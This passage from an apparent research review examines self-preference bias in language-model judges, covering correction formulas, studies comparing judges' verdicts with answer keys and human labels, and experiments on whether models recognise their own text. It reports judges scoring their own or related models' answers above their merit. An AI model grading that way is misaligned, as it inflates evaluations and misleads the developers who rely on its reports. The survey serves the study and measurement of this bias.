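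$$SP_j = (\bar s_{j \to j} - \bar s_{j \to \text{others}}) - (\bar s_{\text{peers} \to j} - \bar s_{\text{peers} \to \text{others}})$$

Here $\bar s_{a \to b}$ is the average score that $a$ gives to $b$. A generous judge raises both scores in the first bracket, so its generosity cancels. A strong model raises both brackets, so its quality cancels too.

The study, by employees of K-Dense, had nine models carry out 178 scientific requests from users of K-Dense's product. Three models, two of them among the nine, graded the results out of ten without seeing the writers' names. GPT-5.6 Sol favored itself by 0.83 points, and Grok 4.5 favored itself by 0.11. Sol was the strictest judge and the only one to rank Sol first. It gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other two gave it 8.15 and 8.29. Sol also had the largest bias in the medical study, so the finding that Sol favors itself most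 holds across two tasks and two ways of grading.

The correction can change which judge looks most biased. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, tested models on the psychological safety of conversations, a subject closer to moral advice. GPT, Claude and Gemini each wrote 1,000 replies in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching, and each graded all 3,000 from 0 to 5. Gemini scored its own replies 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. GPT and Claude each scored their own about 0.12 points lower than the other two judges did, which Keeman and Keeman read as mild self-criticism.

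Gemini was the most lenient judge, with an average score of 4.56, and Claude was the strictest, at 3.67. Applying the formula from Brueckner and colleagues to the published averages gives about +0.4 for Gemini, −0.1 for GPT and +0.8 for Claude. Claude graded the other models' replies much more harshly than the other judges did, but graded its own about the same as they did. With only three judges, a single low average can strongly affect the result, and Claude's average of 2.68 for Gemini's replies accounts for much of Claude's result.

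### Comparing along a row or down a column

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied family preference with pairwise comparisons among four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge graded its own text. Each of four judges compared all six pairings of families on 194 prompts in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. When a judge picked different winners in the two orders, each answer got half a point.

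The results form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate family. Each cell $P(j,c)$ is the average support that judge $j$ gave candidate $c$, between 0 and 1. Every comparison divides one point between two answers, so each row averages 0.5 and leniency has no effect. What remains is

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support it gets from this particular judge. The strengths sum to zero across the four candidates, and the extra support sums to zero along every row and down every column.

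An obvious way to measure a judge's bias toward its own family $f$ is to compare that family's cell with the rest of the judge's row:

$$P(f,f) - \tfrac13\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \tfrac43\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

The result includes $b_f$, so a judge from a strong family looks biased even if it has no bias. Comparing the same cell with the rest of its column removes the problem, because $b_f$ is in every cell of the column and cancels:

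$$P(f,f) - \tfrac13\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \tfrac43\,\gamma_{ff}$$

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620. Its row sums to 2, so it gave the other three families an average of 0.460, and the row comparison shows a bias of 0.160. The other three judges also scored Qwen's answers relatively high, at 0.544, so the column comparison shows a bias of 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076, less than half the row figure.

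The row comparison makes the opposite error for Yi. The Yi judge gave its own family 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, so the row comparison shows no bias. But the other judges gave Yi's answers only 0.421, which makes the column difference 0.076, the same as Qwen's. Across the four families, the row comparison correlated at 0.95 with the strength of a family's answers, so it mostly measured which family wrote better.

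In the column comparison, each judge supported its own family more than the other three judges did on average, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. The overall difference was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Part of this difference arises because the other judges favor their own families and so give less support to the family being compared. Relative to the average of all four judges, the extra support is three quarters as large, about 5 points. However, 55.4% of pairs produced a different winner when the order changed, and counting these as ties erased any family preference they contained.

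The other judges might have undervalued these answers, so Awuni and colleagues also collected human verdicts. Three annotators compared 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. The team excluded one annotator for poor agreement and other warning signs, then used the pairs on which the other two agreed. In a regression on 248 of these, the coefficient for belonging to the judge's family was 0.370 without the human verdict and 0.382 with it. If better answers had explained the lift, accounting for human preferences should have reduced the coefficient. The check is imperfect because the two annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs, and the answers may differ in ways they missed. The lift did shrink when the team accounted for how predictable each text was to the judge.

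### Models with no bias or a negative one

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used people's scores as the reference for every answer and found less uniform results. Their regression covers 5,364 answers to 596 prompts, written by nine models that also served as judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own answers at equal human-rated quality. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human ratings warranted. Llama's negative bias was mostly in faithfulness, meaning whether an answer sticks to the material the model was given. People rated the models similarly on that criterion, but the Llama judges marked all answers down, and their own most of all.

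The GPT and Claude judges also favored other models in their families, while the Llama and Mistral judges didn't. These effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0 on a normalized scale, and the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as large as the self-preference.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more prone to self-preference, but the methods also differ. Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with averages from judges in other families and found much the same pattern, so the choice of reference probably doesn't explain why some models appeared unbiased.

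### Judges that can't tell answers apart

A judge that can't distinguish good answers from bad ones can seem to favor itself. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to assign judges efficiently, had five models grade one another on general chat questions. A small Qwen model gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 out of ten, with itself tied for first place. Each of the other four judges ranked Qwen last. The formula from Brueckner and colleagues gives Qwen a self-preference of about 1.8 points, even though Qwen treated its own answers almost exactly like everyone else's. Giving all models equal scores helps the weakest one, which in this case was Qwen.

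The same problem may inflate other results for weak models. Teja and colleagues had eleven models grade one another's answers to questions about images, using a reference answer. After correction for ability and leniency, all eleven favored themselves, by 2.6 percentage points on average. The weakest model had by far the largest bias, 12.9 points. In the medical study, the other judges placed Qwen 3.8 27B's answers seventh on average. If one in eight of Qwen's rankings had been random, its own answers would have risen by about 0.3 places, which is its whole measured bias. Yi's support for its own family, 0.497, is also about what coin tosses would produce.

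Random ranking can't explain the results for stronger models, because it pulls every answer toward the middle. The other judges placed Terra's and Opus's answers in the upper half, so random ranking would have lowered them. Sol's answers were near the middle, and random ranking would have raised them by only 0.2 places, far less than the observed 2.94.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that such judges could account for an entire average effect. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences and repeated the task 30 times. The models wrote no prose, but a simple classifier could identify the model from its choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. All ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had made them.

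With controls for leniency and the quality of the selections, judges gave their own choices an extra 0.18 points. Two judges placed at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every criterion. Without those two judges, the extra fell to 0.003 points. Individual judges still varied widely, so the average doesn't show that each one was neutral.

This experiment bears on the difference between familiar style and shared belief. Every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so a judge could favor its own only by sharing the taste behind the choice. On average, the judges that discriminated between selections did not favor their own. But a taste in story elements is very different from a view about whether loyalty to a colleague outweighs a patient's safety, and a judge may hold such a view more consistently.

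### When the other judges are wrong

When all the judges score the same answer, differences in answer quality can't explain differences in their scores, but the judges' errors still can. A model may score its own answer higher than other judges do because it overrates the answer or because they underrate it. Suppose a model gives a nurse advice that depends on the patient being due another dose that night. If the model accounts for that dose when it grades the advice and the other judges don't, its higher score is correct.

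In a study by Brueckner and colleagues, Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth. The team couldn't tell whether Sol was biased toward its own family or the judges really differed in how they assessed quality.

A majority vote doesn't settle such a disagreement, because judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine judges label items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5%, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different model families still shared errors.

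The average bias across a group of judges can be measured more reliably than the bias of any one judge. In the medical study, the eight judges placed their own answers at 3.4 on average. The average place in a ranking of eight answers is 4.5, so whichever ranking is correct, the judges placed their own answers about 1.1 places too high on average. Mistakes by the other judges can't explain that figure, because it uses only each judge's placement of its own answers. But measuring how much of the error belongs to Sol or to Opus requires knowing where their answers should have been placed.

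This reasoning requires a single correct ranking, but a moral dilemma may have several defensible ones. A model that weights loyalty heavily and one that weights safety heavily could each rank its own advice first without making a clear mistake. Their disagreement would still show that the grade depends on the judge, which matters to a developer who wants to report improvement.

None of these studies tested a student trained on the judge's text, so applying their results to such a student is an inference. The family results come closest, since the judge grades text from a related model. A developer can use the same design by having the generator and several outside judges score the student's answers from before and after training. If the generator's scores rise much more than the other judges' scores, the student's real improvement can't explain the difference, because every judge graded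 the same answers.

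## Studies that check judges against correct answers

A model that solves 80% of a set of problems should usually prefer its own solutions to those of a model that solves 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been right to rank its own medical answers higher than the other judges did. Four studies compare a judge's verdicts with an outside standard of quality to try to separate justified preference from bias.

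### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions and a set of programming exercises with tests. Eleven open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models, from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair in both orders, without the models' names, and could declare a tie.

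Two of the measures use only pairs in which exactly one answer is correct:

$$\text{legitimate share} = \Pr(\text{own answer correct} \mid \text{judge picks own})$$

$$\text{harmful rate} = \Pr(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{rival's answer correct})$$

A judge can have a high legitimate share and a high harmful rate at once. Suppose that in 100 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the judge's own answer is correct in 95, and it picks its own in 93 of those 95 and in 4 of the other 5. Its legitimate share is 93/97, or 96%, and its harmful rate is 80%. The strongest models in the study had roughly this pattern. The table gives percentages for five of the eleven judges. "Picks own" covers all pairs, including those where both answers are right or both are wrong.

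| Judge | Math: picks own | Math: legitimate share | Math: harmful rate | Knowledge: picks own | Knowledge: legitimate share | Knowledge: harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.9 | 51.8 | 32.7 | 5.0 | 33.3 | 30.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.0 | 70.9 | 56.5 | 16.8 | 67.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.5 | 93.5 | 56.9 | 29.1 | 69.4 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.3 | 96.6 | 34.3 | 57.5 | 88.8 | 73.4 |
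| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2 | 97.3 | 86.2 | 52.5 | 84.1 | 73.5 |

Models that were better at solving problems picked their own answers more often, and more of those choices were correct. They were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between accuracy at a task and accuracy at judging it. So the objection is largely right about strong models. But the harmful rate also tended to rise with ability, clearly in mathematics and knowledge and weakly in programming. Strong models made fewer mistakes, but they were more likely to pick their own answer when it was wrong. Llama-3.3-70B was an exception in mathematics, with a harmful rate close to that of the weakest model.

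The harmful rate is the relevant one for a developer comparing a student with its generator, because the student can beat the generator only where the generator is wrong.

The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B is an average over seven rivals, each weighted equally. The rate was 100% against five of them, but those five figures come from a handful of problems because Qwen seldom fails a problem that a much weaker model solves. The rate was 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. The rates varied even more on the knowledge questions, where Qwen preferred its own wrong answer every time the correct one came from the 1-billion-parameter Llama, but only 21% of the time when it came from GPT-4o. A judge that favored general polish, rather than anything particular to its own text, could produce the same pattern.

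### Gold judgments in place of a key

Requests for advice or explanation have no answer key, so in *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used "gold judgments", the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The judges they tested came from other model families. Each judge compared its own answers with another model's on 500 prompts from each of three datasets, covering general instructions, German-to-English translation and truthfulness.

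Their bias score, called DBG, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold panel gives the same answers. The theory behind it treats a verdict as a matter of probability:

$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, $b$ is the judge's bias toward its own answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability of winning. The apparent bias can depend on the reference used. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B's, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so comparing the two judges would suggest that Qwen favored itself. The gold panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, which suggests that Qwen slightly underrated them.

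The same bias $b$ produces a smaller score when one answer is much better than the other, because $\sigma$ flattens out there. With $b = 0.5$, the score is 12 points when the answers are equally good but only 2 points when $\delta = 3$. A judge whose answers are far better than its rival's can therefore have a substantial bias but a score near zero.

The panel is also a rough substitute for human opinion. On 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, people preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time and the panel preferred it 66% of the time. But people and the panel agreed on only 74 of the pairs, and at those rates they would have agreed on about 54 by chance.

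Larger models had lower scores. When the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B judged each other's answers, the 8B model scored 21.6 points and the 70B model scored 0.4. Among Qwen2.5 models paired with Llama-3.1-70B, the score fell from 41.7 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.1 at 14 billion. This seems to contradict the harmful rates from mathematics, which rose with size. Training a model to reason at length did not reliably lower its score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 4.8 points, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

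Style accounted for part of the bias. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in a uniform "attractive" style, the bias score of the base Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The remaining bias may come from content or from traces of style that the rewriting didn't remove.

The result on training data is the closest to the case of a generator and its student. Chen, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. In comparisons between the two, Llama's bias fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The makers' own chat versions, trained on different data, had biases of 6.1 and 7.6 points. Shared training data seems to make two models' answers more alike, so each judge favors its own less. By the same reasoning, a generator might favor its own answers less over its student's than over an unrelated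 model's. It might also favor its student's answers over an unrelated model's, but the experiment did not test this.

### When another model wrote the wrong answer

Every harmful choice occurs on a question that the judge got wrong. Such questions are hard for the judge, so it may be guessing, and it might have chosen the wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a control for this, the evaluator-quality baseline.

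The control keeps the question and the better answer, and replaces the judge's own losing answer with one from another model, the proxy, that also lost. The measure is the difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{excess} = p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{proxy}}$$

Here $p_{\text{own}}$ is the probability that the judge votes for its own losing answer over the rival's winning one, and $p_{\text{proxy}}$ is the probability that it votes for the proxy's losing answer over that same winner. If there are several proxies, $p_{\text{proxy}}$ is the average across them. A judge that guesses votes for both losing answers equally often, so the difference is zero.

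Roytburg and colleagues reran earlier experiments with this control, including those on mathematics, knowledge and programming, as well as those with gold judgments. The table shows how the effect of model size changed in the experiments with gold judgments. It covers Qwen2.5 models on general instructions, where the winning answer came from Llama-3.1-70B. The first two columns of figures give the judge's average probability of voting for a losing answer, in percent, and the last gives the difference in percentage points.

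| Qwen2.5 judge | Own losing answer | Proxy's losing answer | Excess for own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| 3B | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8 | 32.5 | 3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |

The smallest model chose at random. Its DBG score was 41.7 points because it gave its own poor answers about half the wins, and it would have done the same for any other model's poor answers. The 32-billion-parameter model made far fewer mistakes, but it was about twice as likely to choose an answer that should have lost when that answer was its own. By this measure, self-preference grows with model size, as it did in mathematics.

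The larger models' excess may have another cause. The gold panel's verdict shows only that both answers lost, and a strong model's losing answer may be better than its proxy's, in which case the judge should give it more support. The proxies were about as good on average as the judges they stood in for, since the two groups' win rates correlated at 0.85, but that doesn't guarantee a fair match on each question. The problem is smaller in mathematics, where both answers are wrong.

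Roytburg and colleagues report results for 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset. In 28 of these, which the paper gives as 51%, the judge's excess preference for its own answer remained statistically significant. Across the 50 combinations that did not involve news summaries, the baseline reduced the harmful rate by an average of 89.6%, leaving about 10% of the measured effect unexplained.

The conference page for *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes the 89.6% figure in two misleading ways, neither of which fits the published results. The abstract implies that the results that stayed significant covered 89.6% of all self-preference. The plain-language summary treats the figure as the share of reported instances that show no real self-preference.

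Even read correctly, the 89.6% reduction makes the remaining bias seem smaller than it is for some judges. A judge that guesses at random starts with a harmful rate of 50% and drops to zero, which counts as a 100% reduction even though random guessing isn't self-preference. A judge that favors the proxy counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Considerable bias remained for strong models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers in mathematics 20 points more support than a proxy's, though on only 20 examples. Llama-3.3-70B's excess on knowledge questions was 23 points.

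The excess also varied by task. It stayed significant in 9 of 22 results for mathematics and programming, and in 11 of 14 for general instructions, translation and truthfulness, which are closer to moral advice. On news summaries, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less support than a proxy's. Other models supplied the labels for all of these open-ended tasks.

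The bias that the baseline removes still matters to a developer whose model grades its own student. A model that overvalues loyalty will support a proxy's bad advice as readily as its own, so the baseline comparison shows no self-preference. But the model will also support the same advice from its student, which can inflate the student's grade even though authorship makes no difference.

In one robustness check, Roytburg and colleagues kept only proxies that had reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. This partly separates a judge's preference for its own text from its tendency to favor the conclusion it reached. Averaged over mathematics, programming and knowledge, eight of the eleven judges gave their own answers no more support than the proxies' answers. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B still gave their own answers 8 to 13 points more. Because the two answers share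 a conclusion, this extra support must come from differences in reasoning or wording.

### Pairs of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare answers that are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 general prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored each answer from 0 to 10 on five qualities such as accuracy and depth. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

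Each of the 20 models then judged pairs made up of its own answer and an equal one, in both orders. A vote for itself counted only if it chose its own answer both times. The bias is

$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of pairs in which the judge chose itself twice, and $\rho_{\text{null}}$ is how often it chose a designated answer twice when both answers came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the largest bias: it chose itself in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, so $\beta$ was +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, with 19.3% against 42.2%, or −0.229. In all, 17 of the 20 models differed significantly from zero, and nine of these favored other models' answers over their own.

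Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could pick the better answer in 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen did so at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favored themselves by more than 0.08, four favored others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between, so a capable judge is not necessarily neutral. LongCat was the most accurate, at 87%, and Grok-4-Fast was nearly as accurate, at 85%, with a bias of only +0.035. The thirteen models' accuracies were too similar, at 81% to 87%, to show whether bias rises or falls with judging ability. Across all 20 models, the quality of a model's answers had no clear relation to its bias.

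The baseline does not remove a judge's general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. By their definition, each pair of outside answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the designated one. If the judge picks the same answer both times, exactly one of the two entries counts. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whichever kind of answer it prefers. If LongCat favored long answers and also wrote them, its $\rho$ would rise but its baseline would not. Part of its +0.307 could be length bias, and part of Claude's −0.229 could be a bias against some feature that Claude's answers happen to have.

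"Equal quality" also depends on the two scoring models. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin that defined a tie. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality and agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable for a sample that deliberately favored close calls, but they still disagreed on about one pair in five.

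### Dilemmas without a key

The harmful rate can't be calculated without knowing which answer is better. For a dilemma with no accepted answer, a judge's vote for itself could be legitimate or harmful, and there is no way to tell which from the vote alone. Chen, Wei and colleagues argue, plausibly but without testing it, that the patterns they found will probably persist in subjective tasks, because the same model with the same training produces the verdicts.

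Gold panels and equal-quality pairs both rely on other models' judgments. If those models overvalue loyalty as much as the judge does, the judge's vote for bad advice will count as legitimate. A detailed rubric does not solve the problem either, since Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-preference persisted even with fully objective rubrics.

People can supply the missing labels, but errors in those labels inflate the harmful rate. For example, suppose a judge always picks the better answer and the human labels are right 80% of the time. If the judge's own answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, the labels will wrongly mark it as worse in 12 of those and rightly mark it as worse in 32 of the other 40. The judge picks its own answer in the 12, so its apparent harmful rate is 12/44, or 27%. If its answer is better in 90 pairs, the rate is 18/26, or 69%. A perfect judge therefore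 seems biased, and a stronger model seems more biased than a weaker one. The same pattern appeared in mathematics, where the answer key is reliable. The evaluator-quality baseline would cancel this effect only if the proxies were as good as the judge.

Adding annotators reduces the distortion slowly. If three people make independent errors, their majority is right about 90% of the time, and the perfect judge with 90 better answers would still have an apparent harmful rate of 51%. A majority vote helps less if the annotators make the same mistakes, as people from similar backgrounds may do on moral questions.

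A developer could limit the test to dilemmas on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether a nurse may falsify a chart to hide a fatal error, so that the labels are close to a real answer key. But a capable generator will answer most of these correctly, which leaves few cases for measuring a harmful rate. Its behavior on them also may not predict its behavior on dilemmas where loyalty and safety are harder to weigh.

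## Experiments on whether judges recognize their own text

Most of the judges in the experiments so far did not know which model had written each answer, so something in the text must have led them to favor their own. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. A judge may recognize its own text and favor it for that reason, or it may favor any text it finds easy to predict, and its own is usually the easiest. The judge did not write the student's text, so the student may gain nothing if the bias depends on recognition. But the student should gain if the judge favors predictable text, because training made the student's text resemble the judge's.

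### The recognition hypothesis

Panickssery and colleagues proposed the recognition hypothesis in 2024 and tested it on news summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model each summarized 1,000 articles from each of two datasets that also contained summaries by people. A model then saw its own summary of an article alongside another author's and had to identify its own. In a separate prompt, it had to choose the better one.

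GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-3.5 struggled to distinguish its summaries from GPT-4's, and Llama 2 could effectively distinguish its own summaries only from human-written ones.

To test whether recognition affects preference, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. Training on 500 examples raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a version of a model recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. It also held when the team trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other.

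To test whether fine-tuning had changed the models' preferences for reasons unrelated to recognition, the team trained other versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and still others to always answer "1" or to answer at random. All of these versions showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference, so where unrelated training changed recognition, preference changed to match. The training might also have earned the models' summaries higher grades by improving them, but evaluators gave the new summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the old ones, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

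Panickssery and colleagues present these results as evidence, but not proof, that self-recognition and self-preference are causally linked. They could not rule out every property that might affect both, and they wrote that proof would require tools that did not yet exist for tracing causes inside a language model. They also had no human ratings of quality, so some of the preference may have been justified.

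Evidence from the fine-tuning experiments concerns a model's general ability to recognize its own text, and doesn't establish that a judge favors a particular summary because it recognizes it. On individual pairs from one dataset, the correlation between GPT-3.5's confidence that a summary was its own and its preference for that summary rose from 0.41 before fine-tuning to 0.74 after. For Llama 2, the correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.58. The fine-tuning may also have taught the models to choose their own summary from any pair, regardless of the question. In that case, the experiment shows that recognition can drive preference, but not that it does so in an ordinary judge.

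Later studies found the same association outside news summaries. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to recognize its own text in one setting can improve recognition in others, and can also make the model favor its own answers more when it judges responses to general instructions. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between self-recognition and self-preference in about 6,700 comparisons where the judge's own answer was the worse one.

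### Choosing the best answer instead of one's own

A correlation between self-recognition and self-preference could also arise because a model's preferences influence which text it identifies as its own. If it can't distinguish its own answer from the others, it may pick the one it rates highest. Its recognition and preference choices will then agree even though it recognized nothing.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found this pattern in ten models. They asked each model to write questions, similar to a bank's security questions, whose answers would help it tell its own text from another model's. All ten models answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and the team removed answers that named a model or its maker. Each model then tried to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

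Some models picked their own answers more often than chance, but others did so less often than chance, which random guessing would not explain. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Weak models systematically picked strong models' answers as their own. When Davidson and colleagues instead asked which answer each model preferred, the overall pattern was the same. They suggest that training on human preferences pushes a model toward the answer people would rate highest, so the best available answer resembles what it would have written.

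Distinctive phrasing helped some models recognize their own answers. When answers were limited to 100 words, Opus picked its own 62% of the time if the answer was plain and 82% of the time if it began with a preamble. Llama 3 70B, which tended to compliment the user or express excitement about the question, went from 67% to 80%. A student can easily learn openings like these from its generator.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten newer models a harder test. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Each model then read all the texts one at a time and said whether it had written them. A model that always said no would have been right 90% of the time, but average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. When the models had to name the author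 from a list of ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, which is about chance. On the long texts, 97.7% of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts.

In their written reasoning about who wrote a text, the models often described GPT and Claude as top-tier and attributed the better writing to them. GPT-5 once leaned toward denying authorship because it wasn't certain, and another time it dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet. Bai and colleagues conclude that recognition is probably not the main cause of self-preference, though they allow that companies may have trained their models not to claim authorship. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a judge could respond to signs of its own authorship without being able to name the author.

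The same habit of claiming good text could explain much of what Panickssery and colleagues found before fine-tuning. GPT-4 was the strongest of their three models and the best at identifying its own summaries. The weaker models had trouble distinguishing their summaries only from those of stronger models, and all three had the least trouble with summaries by people, which they also preferred least. St. Amand and colleagues, who tested 13 to 21 models per experiment, likewise found that models' tendency to claim high-quality text was a dominant confound. But this tendency can't easily explain accuracy above 90% after fine-tuning, which requires the summaries to contain clues to their author.

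### Recognition inside the model

Several studies have looked for clues to authorship in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked three models with about 8 billion parameters whether they had written a text shown on its own. Average accuracy was between 39% and 49%, no better than guessing. The team then built a classifier that predicted a text's author from the activations, and used its prediction to steer the model's reply. Accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for a DeepSeek model. The activations therefore held information about authorship that the models' replies did not reflect.

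In *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026), four small models summarized news articles in a sentence or two. The researchers averaged each model's activations over a summary and fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the model's own summaries from human ones. Given one of each, the classifier ranked them correctly at least 98.5% of the time, even without the original article. Because people wrote all the comparison summaries, the classifier may have detected machine-written text in general rather than one model's writing. The result also doesn't show that a judge uses this signal when grading.

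Some models can report directly whether they wrote a text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) showed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct one-sentence news summaries, about 30 of each kind, and measured the probability it gave to having written them. The probability was 85% to 88% for its own summaries and nearly zero for summaries by people. It was about as high for summaries by a base model, which has not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the model wrote as a librarian, it later claimed the text with a probability of 89%, but when it wrote as a pirate, the probability was only 5%. The model seems to recognize a style it could have written in, which is a looser test than authorship, and a student's text might pass it.

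A companion paper, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), reports a related signal in five models after such training. It measures entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token, regardless of which token follows. Every model was less uncertain while processing its own text than any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, where entropy dropped by 0.1 to 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm). That is roughly equivalent to having a tenth to a third fewer plausible next tokens. However, the five-model comparison presented each text as the model's own reply, whereas a judge usually reads answers inside a user's message.

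Models may also recognize their own output in a way that would not help a judge. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted a representation of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intended. The model appears to check what it was computing before the word appeared, and a judge that reads an answer in a new conversation has no record of the computations that produced it.

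### Why the results differ

*Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), a study of how models describe their own behavior, still called self-recognition contested. Differences in the tests explain much of the dispute.

A model that sees only one text has no second text to compare it with, so it must decide how much resemblance is enough to call the text its own. A strong tendency to answer yes or no can then hide a real ability to discriminate. In the summary experiments, GPT-4 was the only model that could tell authors apart from a single text, yet it denied writing almost everything, including its own summaries. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to say they had written everything.

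How well a model recognizes its own text also depends on who wrote the alternatives. Telling its own summary from a journalist's is much easier than picking its own essay out of ten models' essays, since the models have learned from overlapping data and similar human preferences. Who wrote the alternatives probably matters more than length. Accuracy in *Know Thyself?* was lower at 500 words than at 100, even though longer texts should contain more clues, while the large Llama model succeeded with a single sentence when the other author was a person.

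St. Amand and colleagues found that accuracy also varied substantially with the task that produced the text, such as coding, and with whether the text appeared as the user's message or the model's reply. No single percentage can therefore describe how well a model recognizes its own text. None of these experiments used moral dilemmas. A judge comparing two worked answers about a nurse's duties sees both texts and the question, which should make recognition easier, but the answers come from two versions of the same student, not from the judge itself.

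### Familiarity and perplexity

The rival account does not require the judge to know anything about authorship. It says that judges favor text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge gives to each token after reading the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

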